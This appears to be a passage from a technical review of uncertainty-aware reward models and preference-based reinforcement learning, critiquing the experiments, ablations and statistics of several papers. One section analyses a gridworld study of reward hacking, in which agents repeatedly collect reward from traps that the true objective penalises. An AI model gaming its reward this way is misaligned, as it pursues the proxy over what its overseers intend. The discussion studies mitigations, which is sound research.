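On both robots, UA-PbRL has about half as many violations as the next best method, and the differences are large compared with the spread over seeds. UA-PbRL does not avoid the region simply by stopping short of it. An Ant standing at the near edge of the region for all 400 steps would be about 6.2 units from its goal and would score roughly −2,500, while UA-PbRL averages −2,215 even over its worst episodes.

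Avoiding the risky region lowers the average reward. On Ant, UA-PbRL earns 128 less on average than the average-return version and 313 less than D-PbRL. On Swimmer, it has the lowest average of all the methods.

Xu and colleagues also varied the CVaR level on Ant. Violations were 19.1 at a level of 0.05, 21.8 at 0.1, 30.1 at 0.2 and 53.2 at 1, which is the average-return version. Mean reward at the same levels was −2,084, −1,896, −1,993 and −1,768, with no steady trend. The steady rise in violations shows that the level controls caution, but the level would act on every source of randomness in the critic's predictions.

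### What the ablations rule out

At least three things could explain why the policy avoids the risky region. The policy may respond to the reward model's variance, as Xu and colleagues propose. It may respond to the noisy movement, which is present in the recorded transitions used to train the critic. Or the avoidance may result from CODAC lowering its predicted returns for any action that is rare in the dataset. This third mechanism also depends on scarce data, but the scarce data are transitions, and the comparisons play no role.

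The average-return version of UA-PbRL uses the same reward model as the full method, so the means of the learned rewards can't by themselves explain the drop from 53.2 violations to 21.8. Training for CVaR matters, but this comparison doesn't show which randomness the policy is avoiding. On Ma and colleagues' version of Ant, which uses true rewards instead of a reward model, switching from average return to CVaR cut total violations over 100 episodes from 936 to 348, or by 63%. The same switch cut UA-PbRL's violations by 59%. The tasks differ, because Ma and colleagues put the risk into a random cost and Xu and colleagues put it into movement, but an effect of this size doesn't require uncertainty about the reward function.

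Ma and colleagues' point-mass task, a simpler relative of the mazes, gives stronger evidence for the same point. The data came from an agent that ignored risk and contained no examples of safe behaviour, yet the cautious policy had no violations, compared with 108 for the average-return policy. By contrast, half of Xu and colleagues' runs came from policies that avoided the region, so their agents had safe routes to copy.

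The uniform-prior version is the best evidence for Xu and colleagues' explanation. It keeps the CVaR objective, the noisy movement and the penalty on rare actions, yet it has twice as many violations as the full method on both robots. Movement noise and general caution therefore can't explain the whole effect, and something about the learned prior contributes.

The prior may help through something other than the reward variance. It enters the update that sets each segment's reward, so changing it also changes the mean rewards. On Ant, the version with a uniform prior earned less average reward and had more violations, which suggests that it learned a worse reward overall. Better means could help a policy find a way around the risky region, and the CVaR objective could favour that route by penalising noisy movement. The full method would then need both the prior and the CVaR objective, as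 the ablations show, even if the reward variance had no effect.

D-PbRL could have directly tested whether movement noise alone produces avoidance, but Xu and colleagues don't say whether its policy maximised CVaR or average return. They say only that they replaced the ordinary critic with CODAC, which supports both objectives. If the policy maximised CVaR, its 68.5 violations would be strong evidence that movement noise alone does not produce avoidance. A policy that maximised average return would have no reason to avoid noise, so the violation count would not help answer the question.

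The closest substitute is the CVaR ensemble, though Xu and colleagues don't explain whether disagreement among its members reaches the critic. On Ant, the ensemble has 7 fewer violations than the ordinary reward model, while switching UA-PbRL to CVaR removes 31, which suggests that CVaR needs UA-PbRL's reward distribution to have much effect. The Swimmer results suggest that it doesn't, because the two reductions are almost equal, at 113 and 117.

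### Is the reward variance large enough?

The printed gridworld rewards allow a rough check on the proposed mechanism. In Gridworld 1, the 12 safe cells at −0.052 each add up to about −0.63, while the 11 steps of the risky route add up to roughly 0. An agent that maximises average return should therefore cross the risky region. A cautious agent would go round only if the risky route's worst cases averaged less than −0.63.

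Each risky step has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The reward model draws a separate error for each step, so the standard deviation over the whole route is about 0.27. The worst 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, so the risky route averages −0.47 in its worst 10% of cases, which is still better than the safe route. On these figures, even the cautious agent should cross the risky region, but Xu and colleagues report that it goes around.

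If a single error moved all 11 steps up or down together, the standard deviation would be 0.88 and the worst 10% would average −1.54, so the safe route would score much better. An uncertain reward function could well have errors of this kind, because a mistake about one risky cell probably applies to its neighbours. But drawing separately at each step ignores that connection. Movement noise doesn't obviously explain the detour either, since extra steps in the region barely reduce the learned reward. The penalty on rare actions could still explain it, as could some detail of the gridworld training that the paper leaves out.

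### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest control would set the trained reward model's standard deviations to zero before training the policy for CVaR, leaving the means, the movement noise and the penalty on rare actions unchanged. Violations on Ant would rise from 21.8 towards 53.2 if the reward variance was responsible for the difference, and stay near 21.8 if it wasn't. A second run could shuffle the standard deviations among states to show whether their location matters or any added noise reduces violations.

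*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) instead applies CVaR to uncertainty about the reward function, training a policy that balances expected return against CVaR. The method needs a distribution over plausible reward functions, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that preferences over demonstrations can supply one.

To use this as a control, an experimenter would first average each policy's return over the movement noise, separately for each plausible reward function $R$, and only then take the worst cases:

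$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\,R}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{movement}}\big[\text{return} \mid R\big]\Big).$$

In the earlier example, the action that leads to places worth 60 or 20 has an expected return of 40 under every plausible reward function, so its score is 40. If the other action's +20 and −20 represent two equally plausible reward functions, its expected return is 60 under one and 20 under the other, and its score at the 10% level is 20. CVaR over returns gives 20 for both actions. If a policy trained on the score instead of CVaR over returns still avoided the region, it would be responding to uncertainty about the reward or to a lower average return there.

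An agent might also avoid the risky region because its reward model learned little from the labels, not because the model learned uncertainty. The labels in the mazes favour the risky route, so such a model would give the agent less reason to enter the region. Checking how well each reward model predicts held-out labels would show whether this happened.

### When the experimenter supplies the uncertainty

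*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* isolates the last step, in which a policy uses an uncertainty estimate. An agent crosses a grid towards a goal worth 10, with a cost of 0.1 per step. The grid also contains traps that pay 4 but that the true objective penalises. The method divides the estimated value $\mu$ of each action by a factor that grows with uncertainty. With the paper's default settings, the score is

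$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h},$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among five value networks and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three simulated annotators.

The three annotators give numerical ratings with random errors. For two of them, the errors have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 everywhere. The third annotator's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the experimenter has built the trap locations into the ratings by hand. The standard deviation across the three ratings is typically about 0.61 at a trap and 0.22 elsewhere. With $\sigma_m$ at zero, an action therefore keeps 62% of its value at a trap and 82% elsewhere.

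This discount is mild. An agent that steps in and out of a trap can collect 4 every second move, which is worth about 39 at the paper's discount factor of 0.95. Cutting that to 24 still leaves it worth much more than the goal. Annotator disagreement wasn't enough in the ablations either. Trap visits fell from 16.2 with ordinary Q-learning to 9 with discounting by annotator disagreement alone, 4 with network disagreement alone, and about 0 with both. Calculating both uncertainties without discounting left 13.5 visits, so the policy has to use the estimates to benefit from them.

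On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, the method's agent entered traps 274 times over the final 100 episodes, against 4,290 for a standard deep Q-network. Elsewhere the paper reports only 10 visits for its method on a grid of the same size, also over the final 100 episodes, and doesn't explain the difference. The method's mean reward of 1.23 is a bigger concern. The paper attributes it to avoiding the traps, but an agent that walked straight to the goal would score about 8.2 without entering any trap. At 2.7 visits per episode, the traps alone would have added about 11 to the reward, and even 80 steps would have subtracted only 8. An agent that also reached the goal regularly would have scored far more than 1.23, so this one apparently almost never did.

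The experiment tests whether discounting makes a policy avoid places where the ratings vary. The agent receives the ratings directly and learns no reward model, so the experiment can't show whether a reward model would find those places from comparisons. It also assumes that the misleading rewards are the ones annotators disagree about. If all three annotators confidently gave the trap a 4, their ratings would give no sign that it was misleading. Moving the extra noise from the traps to the goal would test how much the method depends on this assumption, because the same formula would then discount the reward the agent is supposed to seek.

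## Do the results carry over to human labels and language models?

A program generated every label in the maze and robot tasks. Xu and colleagues also trained UA-PbRL on preferences from people, first for simulated robots and then for chatbot answers. Other groups have tested uncertainty-aware reward models on text that several people judged. The true preference probabilities aren't known for human labels, so each of these tests needs some other standard for checking the model's uncertainty.

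### Robots trained on human labels

The human labels came from Uni-RLHF, a public platform that provides preferences for standard robot datasets. Xu and colleagues used two datasets each for a walking robot (Walker) and a running robot (HalfCheetah). The "medium-replay" dataset contains a partly trained agent's practice runs, and "medium-expert" mixes expert runs with weaker ones.

The original tasks are deterministic, so the team added random penalties to the reward. HalfCheetah loses 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step where it exceeds a speed limit (4 or 6, depending on the dataset). Walker loses 30 points with the same probability at each step where it leans more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). A violation is a step beyond the limit. The table gives averages over 100 episodes and four seeds.

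| Dataset | Reward: ordinary model | Reward: CVaR ensemble | Reward: UA-PbRL | Violations: ordinary model | Violations: CVaR ensemble | Violations: UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-replay | 449 | 518 | 679 | 46.3 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 426 | 919 | 1,153 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 13.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 31 | 260 | 384 | 83.4 | 44.1 | 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 553 | 536 | 551 | 105.5 | 62.0 | 49.0 |

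The labellers almost certainly never saw the penalties. Their labels come from the original datasets, and the penalties are numbers added to the reward, which a clip of a running robot wouldn't show anyway. The policy trains on the learned reward, so it has no direct information about the penalties either. The experiment therefore can't show that a reward model learned outcome risk from human labels. It can show whether UA-PbRL avoids fast running and steep leaning for another reason. Xu and colleagues suggest that such behaviour is uncertain because it is rare in the data.

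They give no counts to support this, and it is doubtful for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, because a robot built to run fast may well be above the speed limit for much of an expert run. For Walker, there is a simpler explanation. People would probably mark down a robot leaning by 30 degrees because it looks about to fall, and a reward model could learn that from the labels without any variance. HalfCheetah is the better test because people probably like to see it run fast, so preference conflicts with caution.

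The rewards support this reading. A violation deducts 7 points on average for HalfCheetah and 3 for Walker, so we can add the expected penalties back. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the ordinary agent earned about 1,290 before penalties and UA-PbRL about 890. The ordinary agent ran faster, but its extra penalties almost exactly cancelled that lead, so the final averages barely differ. UA-PbRL averaged 184 over the worst 10% of episodes, against 134 for the ordinary agent, but that difference is within the spread between seeds. On Walker's medium-expert data, UA-PbRL earned about 1,190 before penalties and the ordinary agent about 590. Penalties account for only 127 of the 726 points between their final scores, so UA-PbRL's lead came mostly from walking better.

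These tasks remove one explanation that complicated the earlier robot results, because the robots' movement is not random. But D-PbRL, which combines an ordinary reward model with CODAC's critic, had 23 violations on Walker's medium-replay data and 75 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, compared with 46 and 106 for the ordinary method. D-PbRL's reward model has no variance and the movement has no noise, so some of the avoidance must come from elsewhere, perhaps from CODAC's penalty on rare actions. Xu and colleagues did not run the uniform-prior or average-return versions of UA-PbRL here, so we can't tell how much of the avoidance is due to reward variance.

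### Safer answers from a language model

For their language-model test, Xu and colleagues took 10,000 human comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, and gave priority to the safer response. They fine-tuned two models with standard RLHF, with distributional preference learning and with UA-PbRL. GPT-4o then compared each fine-tuned model's answers to 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm with those of the original model. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model won.

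| Fine-tuning method | Wins with TinyLlama-1.1B | Wins with Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 53.2% | 59.3% |
| Distributional preference learning | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| UA-PbRL | 61.1% | 65.7% |

With 280 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Every method except standard RLHF on TinyLlama clearly beat the original model. The difference between two methods has a standard error of about 4.1 points if we treat their results as independent, so it has to reach about 8 points to be significant at the 5% level. UA-PbRL's lead over standard RLHF is 7.9 points on TinyLlama and 6.4 on Llama-3-8B, so neither is significant on its own. Pooling the two gives a lead of 7.1 points with a standard error of 2.9, which is reasonable evidence of a real improvement. UA-PbRL's lead over distributional preference learning is eight prompts on Llama-3-8B and one on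 TinyLlama, which is no evidence of a difference.

A paired test might be more sensitive, since every method answered the same prompts. On Llama-3-8B, UA-PbRL won on 18 more prompts than standard RLHF. That difference would be significant if the two methods had different results on at most 84 prompts, but Xu and colleagues publish only totals, not results for each prompt. They also don't report repeated training runs, so these standard errors leave out variation between runs.

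Even a clear win for UA-PbRL wouldn't show that its reward model captured uncertainty. Xu and colleagues argue that harmful sentences are rare in the data, so their rewards are uncertain and a cautious policy avoids them. Consistent with this, they selected the 10,000 comparisons to contain more safe responses than harmful ones. But harmful responses also lose most of their comparisons when safety has priority, so their mean reward should be low too, and that alone could lead a policy to avoid them. In the published example, the standard model explains how to falsify a passport and UA-PbRL's model declines. A policy that refused everything would also do well on these prompts, because none of them tests whether the model still answers harmless questions. Comparing the predicted variance of harmful and safe responses would have tested the argument more directly.

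### What several labels per pair can show

A dataset with several human labels per pair gives a partial ground truth. The share of labels favoring one response is a poor estimate of that pair's preference probability. With three labels and a true probability of 0.6, the standard error is 0.28. But even two labels per pair are enough to measure how far a model's predictions are from the truth on average over many pairs.

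Write $p$ for a pair's true preference probability, $\hat p$ for the model's prediction and $Y$ for a label the model hasn't seen, which is 1 or 0. The average squared error of the predictions, called the Brier score, splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat p)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big].$$

The last term is the error that would remain if every prediction were perfect. Two independent labels $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ on the same pair differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so this term is half the rate at which labellers disagree. Subtracting it from the Brier score leaves the model's own error.

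This detects the fault that binned calibration missed in the earlier example, where a model predicts 0.6 for pairs whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3 in equal numbers. The model's Brier score is 0.24. Two labellers disagree on 30% of pairs, and subtracting half that rate leaves a squared error of 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. Its square root is 0.3, which matches the model's actual error on every pair.

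The calculation assumes that the labellers for each pair were drawn at random from one population. It doesn't show why people disagree, and it gives no true value for the variance of a reward.

### Threshold labels on real datasets

Fang and colleagues tested their threshold labels on four datasets with several votes per pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. They turned the votes into shares and counted a tie as half a vote for each side. In PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten reward models, so only the other three datasets contain human disagreement. They also discarded every pair with an even split, which removed the most divisive pairs.

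They compared their method with a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares, another trained on majority votes, and a Gaussian reward model without threshold labels. The threshold labels came from the scores of Skywork, an existing reward model, and two DeepSeek language models. The DeepSeek models rated each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factual correctness and clarity, and a weighted sum combined the ratings into one score. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, so about half of the responses fell between them.

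The table gives accuracy and Brier score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of response pairs in which one response is marked as better. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Backbone and training data | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Gaussian | Thresholds from Skywork | Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
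| Llama 1B, MultiPref | 44.7%, 0.264 | 48.1%, 0.264 | 67.0%, 0.216 | 55.6%, 0.240 | 58.6%, 0.241 |
| Llama 1B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2%, 0.204 | 68.7%, 0.219 | 74.9%, 0.200 | 73.5%, 0.206 | 72.7%, 0.198 |
| Llama 1B, HelpSteer3 | 69.1%, 0.222 | 65.7%, 0.237 | 71.6%, 0.205 | 70.0%, 0.220 | 71.5%, 0.202 |
| Llama 1B, PersonalLLM | 71.3%, 0.239 | 70.6%, 0.236 | 71.7%, 0.210 | 71.7%, 0.216 | 70.3%, 0.223 |
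| Llama 8B, MultiPref | 72.6%, 0.203 | 78.3%, 0.178 | 82.9%, 0.151 | 80.7%, 0.164 | 83.1%, 0.158 |
| Llama 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1%, 0.130 | 88.2%, 0.119 | 88.0%, 0.129 | 88.8%, 0.117 | 87.6%, 0.132 |

The gains are large on MultiPref, where the small Bradley–Terry model is worse than a coin toss, and mostly modest elsewhere. With the 8B backbone on HelpSteer2, the plain Gaussian model has a better Brier score than two of the three threshold versions. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, threshold labels raise the accuracy of the 8B models by at most 1.4 points over the Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. Their Brier scores are between 0.228 and 0.234, not far below the 0.25 that a constant guess would get.

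Part of the gain may come from copying a better judge. Skywork alone is 93.1% accurate on RewardBench, higher than any model in the table, and its threshold labels contain information about which responses it rates highly. Training on them could improve the mean reward even if the learned variance were useless. Copying doesn't explain all of the gain, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 81.7% alone and the 8B model trained on MultiPref with its labels scores 83.1%. A control would train a model with one fixed variance on the same votes and threshold labels. If that model improved as much, identifying the variance would not be the reason for the gain.

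The threshold labels also differ from those in the theory, which come from a value that varies between occasions. Skywork gives each response a single score, and the DeepSeek models ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from their output. A response that scores between the thresholds therefore always passes the lower one and never passes the higher one. The formula for the deviation gives zero for those shares. Any spread the network learns from these labels reflects its difficulty in predicting the other model's score, and human disagreement can enter only through the votes.

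Fang and colleagues have only indirect evidence about the variance itself. In the plain Gaussian model, the predicted mean and deviation were strongly correlated, and threshold labels weakened that correlation. They conclude from this that the labels separate quality from uncertainty. But nobody knows how strongly the two are related in real responses, so a weaker correlation isn't necessarily more accurate.

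In another test, they generated up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts and picked the one with the highest score. Scoring responses by a low quantile of the reward gave better picks than scoring by a high one, as judged by a larger reward model. This suggests that responses with a high predicted deviation tend to be overrated. That would happen if the deviation tracked errors in the mean, even if it didn't track disagreement between people. They could have used the datasets for a more direct test, checking whether the predicted deviations help to predict how votes split on held-out pairs.

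### The RewardUQ benchmark

Fang and colleagues tried to recover variation in value. The February 2026 benchmark *RewardUQ* covers uncertainty from scarce data, and compares four ways of estimating it:

- An ensemble of small networks reads the features of a frozen language model.
- An ensemble of adapters, small sets of added weights, adjusts the language model itself.
- Dropout switches off random features of a fine-tuned model several times and measures how its implied rewards vary.
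- A Bayesian linear layer on frozen features uses the Laplace approximation.

The researchers trained these on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested them on RewardBench. They started from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from versions with up to 8 billion that Skywork had trained on 26 million preference pairs. Among the settings that gave good calibration, they chose the one with the highest score on a measure that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

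The Bayesian layer had the best score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better on the smallest dataset. The starting model and its size mattered most. The two methods with frozen features did much better when the language model had already been trained to judge responses. They scored worse than the two methods that adjust the language model when all of them started from a general model. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

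Much of a better starting model's advantage may come from its accuracy. Suppose two models are each confident in 60% of their correct predictions and 20% of their wrong ones, but one is right 70% of the time and the other 90%. Confidence separates right from wrong predictions equally well in both, yet they score 0.42 and 0.52. The result helps a developer choose a reward model, but it is weaker evidence that the uncertainty estimates improved.

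Calibration differed little between methods. On the two model sizes the paper examines closely, the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities was below 0.1. The probability bounds missed by less than 0.01 on average, though this can also happen simply because the bounds are wide. The size of the uncertainty is also partly conventional, because the bounds are the reward plus or minus the uncertainty times a chosen factor. To save computation, the Bayesian method leaves out the weights $p(1-p)$ from the Laplace formula. In the earlier example with one feature and evenly split labels, this gives a standard deviation of 0.28 after 12 labels, compared with 0.5 from the full formula.

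The benchmark also can't show whether an uncertainty estimate shrinks at the right rate as labels accumulate. The three training sets differ in source as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Predicted spread against repeated human judgements

Collecting many human judgements of each response is expensive, so Banerjee and colleagues instead asked language models to represent a diverse population. The models gave a range of scores for the aesthetic value of a text, and were told to make it wider where people would disagree. The researchers converted a range from 40 to 80 into a reward with a variance of 133, and used the midpoint as the "true" reward. The "true" reward therefore comes from the same answer as the estimate it is used to judge, and the test doesn't check whether real people would disagree that much.

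They then trained 80 policies with the variances and 80 without, and returns varied less among the policies trained with them. The size of the variances may explain this, whether or not they were accurate. In the published algorithm, the variance multiplies the penalty for moving away from the original model, while the ordinary version has a multiplier of 1. A variance of 133 would keep a policy so close to the original that returns could hardly vary. Training with one large multiplier for every response would show whether the individual variances add anything.

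*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses two datasets of repeated human judgements, one with several ratings of each response and the other with several preferences for each pair of responses. People's answers often fell into separate clusters, which a single normal distribution can't represent. The researchers measured the distance between their model's predicted distribution and the distribution of human ratings. When they grouped examples by how much people disagreed, the predicted distribution had multiple peaks more often in the groups with greater disagreement.

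This comes closest to the testbed standard, because it compares a predicted distribution with an observed one for the same response. But the rise in the number of peaks tests ordering, and average ratings near the middle of the scale could produce some of it. Ratings that average 3 out of 5 have room to split into high and low groups, while ratings that average 4.9 do not. Comparing responses with the same average rating would remove this effect.

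Work on images suggests that a model's uncertainty can't be assumed to match disagreement among people. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared the uncertainty of eight image classifiers with disagreement among human annotators on two datasets. Correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, and using disagreement between the classifiers helped only modestly. The classifiers label images rather than predict preferences, so these figures may not carry over to reward models.

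### Which testbed findings carried over?

The behaviour of ordinary reward models carried over well. In theory, a model with one score per option represents a split vote as a small reward gap, and Fang and colleagues found smaller gaps when they trained on vote shares than on majority votes. Training on majority votes usually made the predicted probabilities worse. Learning a variance from comparisons alone also still seems difficult, since the plain Gaussian model had no consistent advantage over Bradley–Terry.

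UA-PbRL's low violation counts also carried over, but its wide lead over the cautious ensemble did not always hold. On Ant, the ensemble reduced violations, relative to the ordinary model, by only a fifth as much as UA-PbRL did. With human labels, its reduction was between 59% and 77% of UA-PbRL's on three datasets and slightly larger than UA-PbRL's on the fourth. UA-PbRL lost average reward on Ant and Swimmer, but on Walker it had the highest average reward of all the methods tested.

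The gridworld's main finding has not been tested on human data. None of these experiments checks whether the predicted variance is higher for behaviour that people have compared less often, or whether it falls by the right amount when they compare it more. None scores joint predictions of several labels for the same pair, or tests whether the spread of a risky outcome shown to labellers appears in the learned reward.
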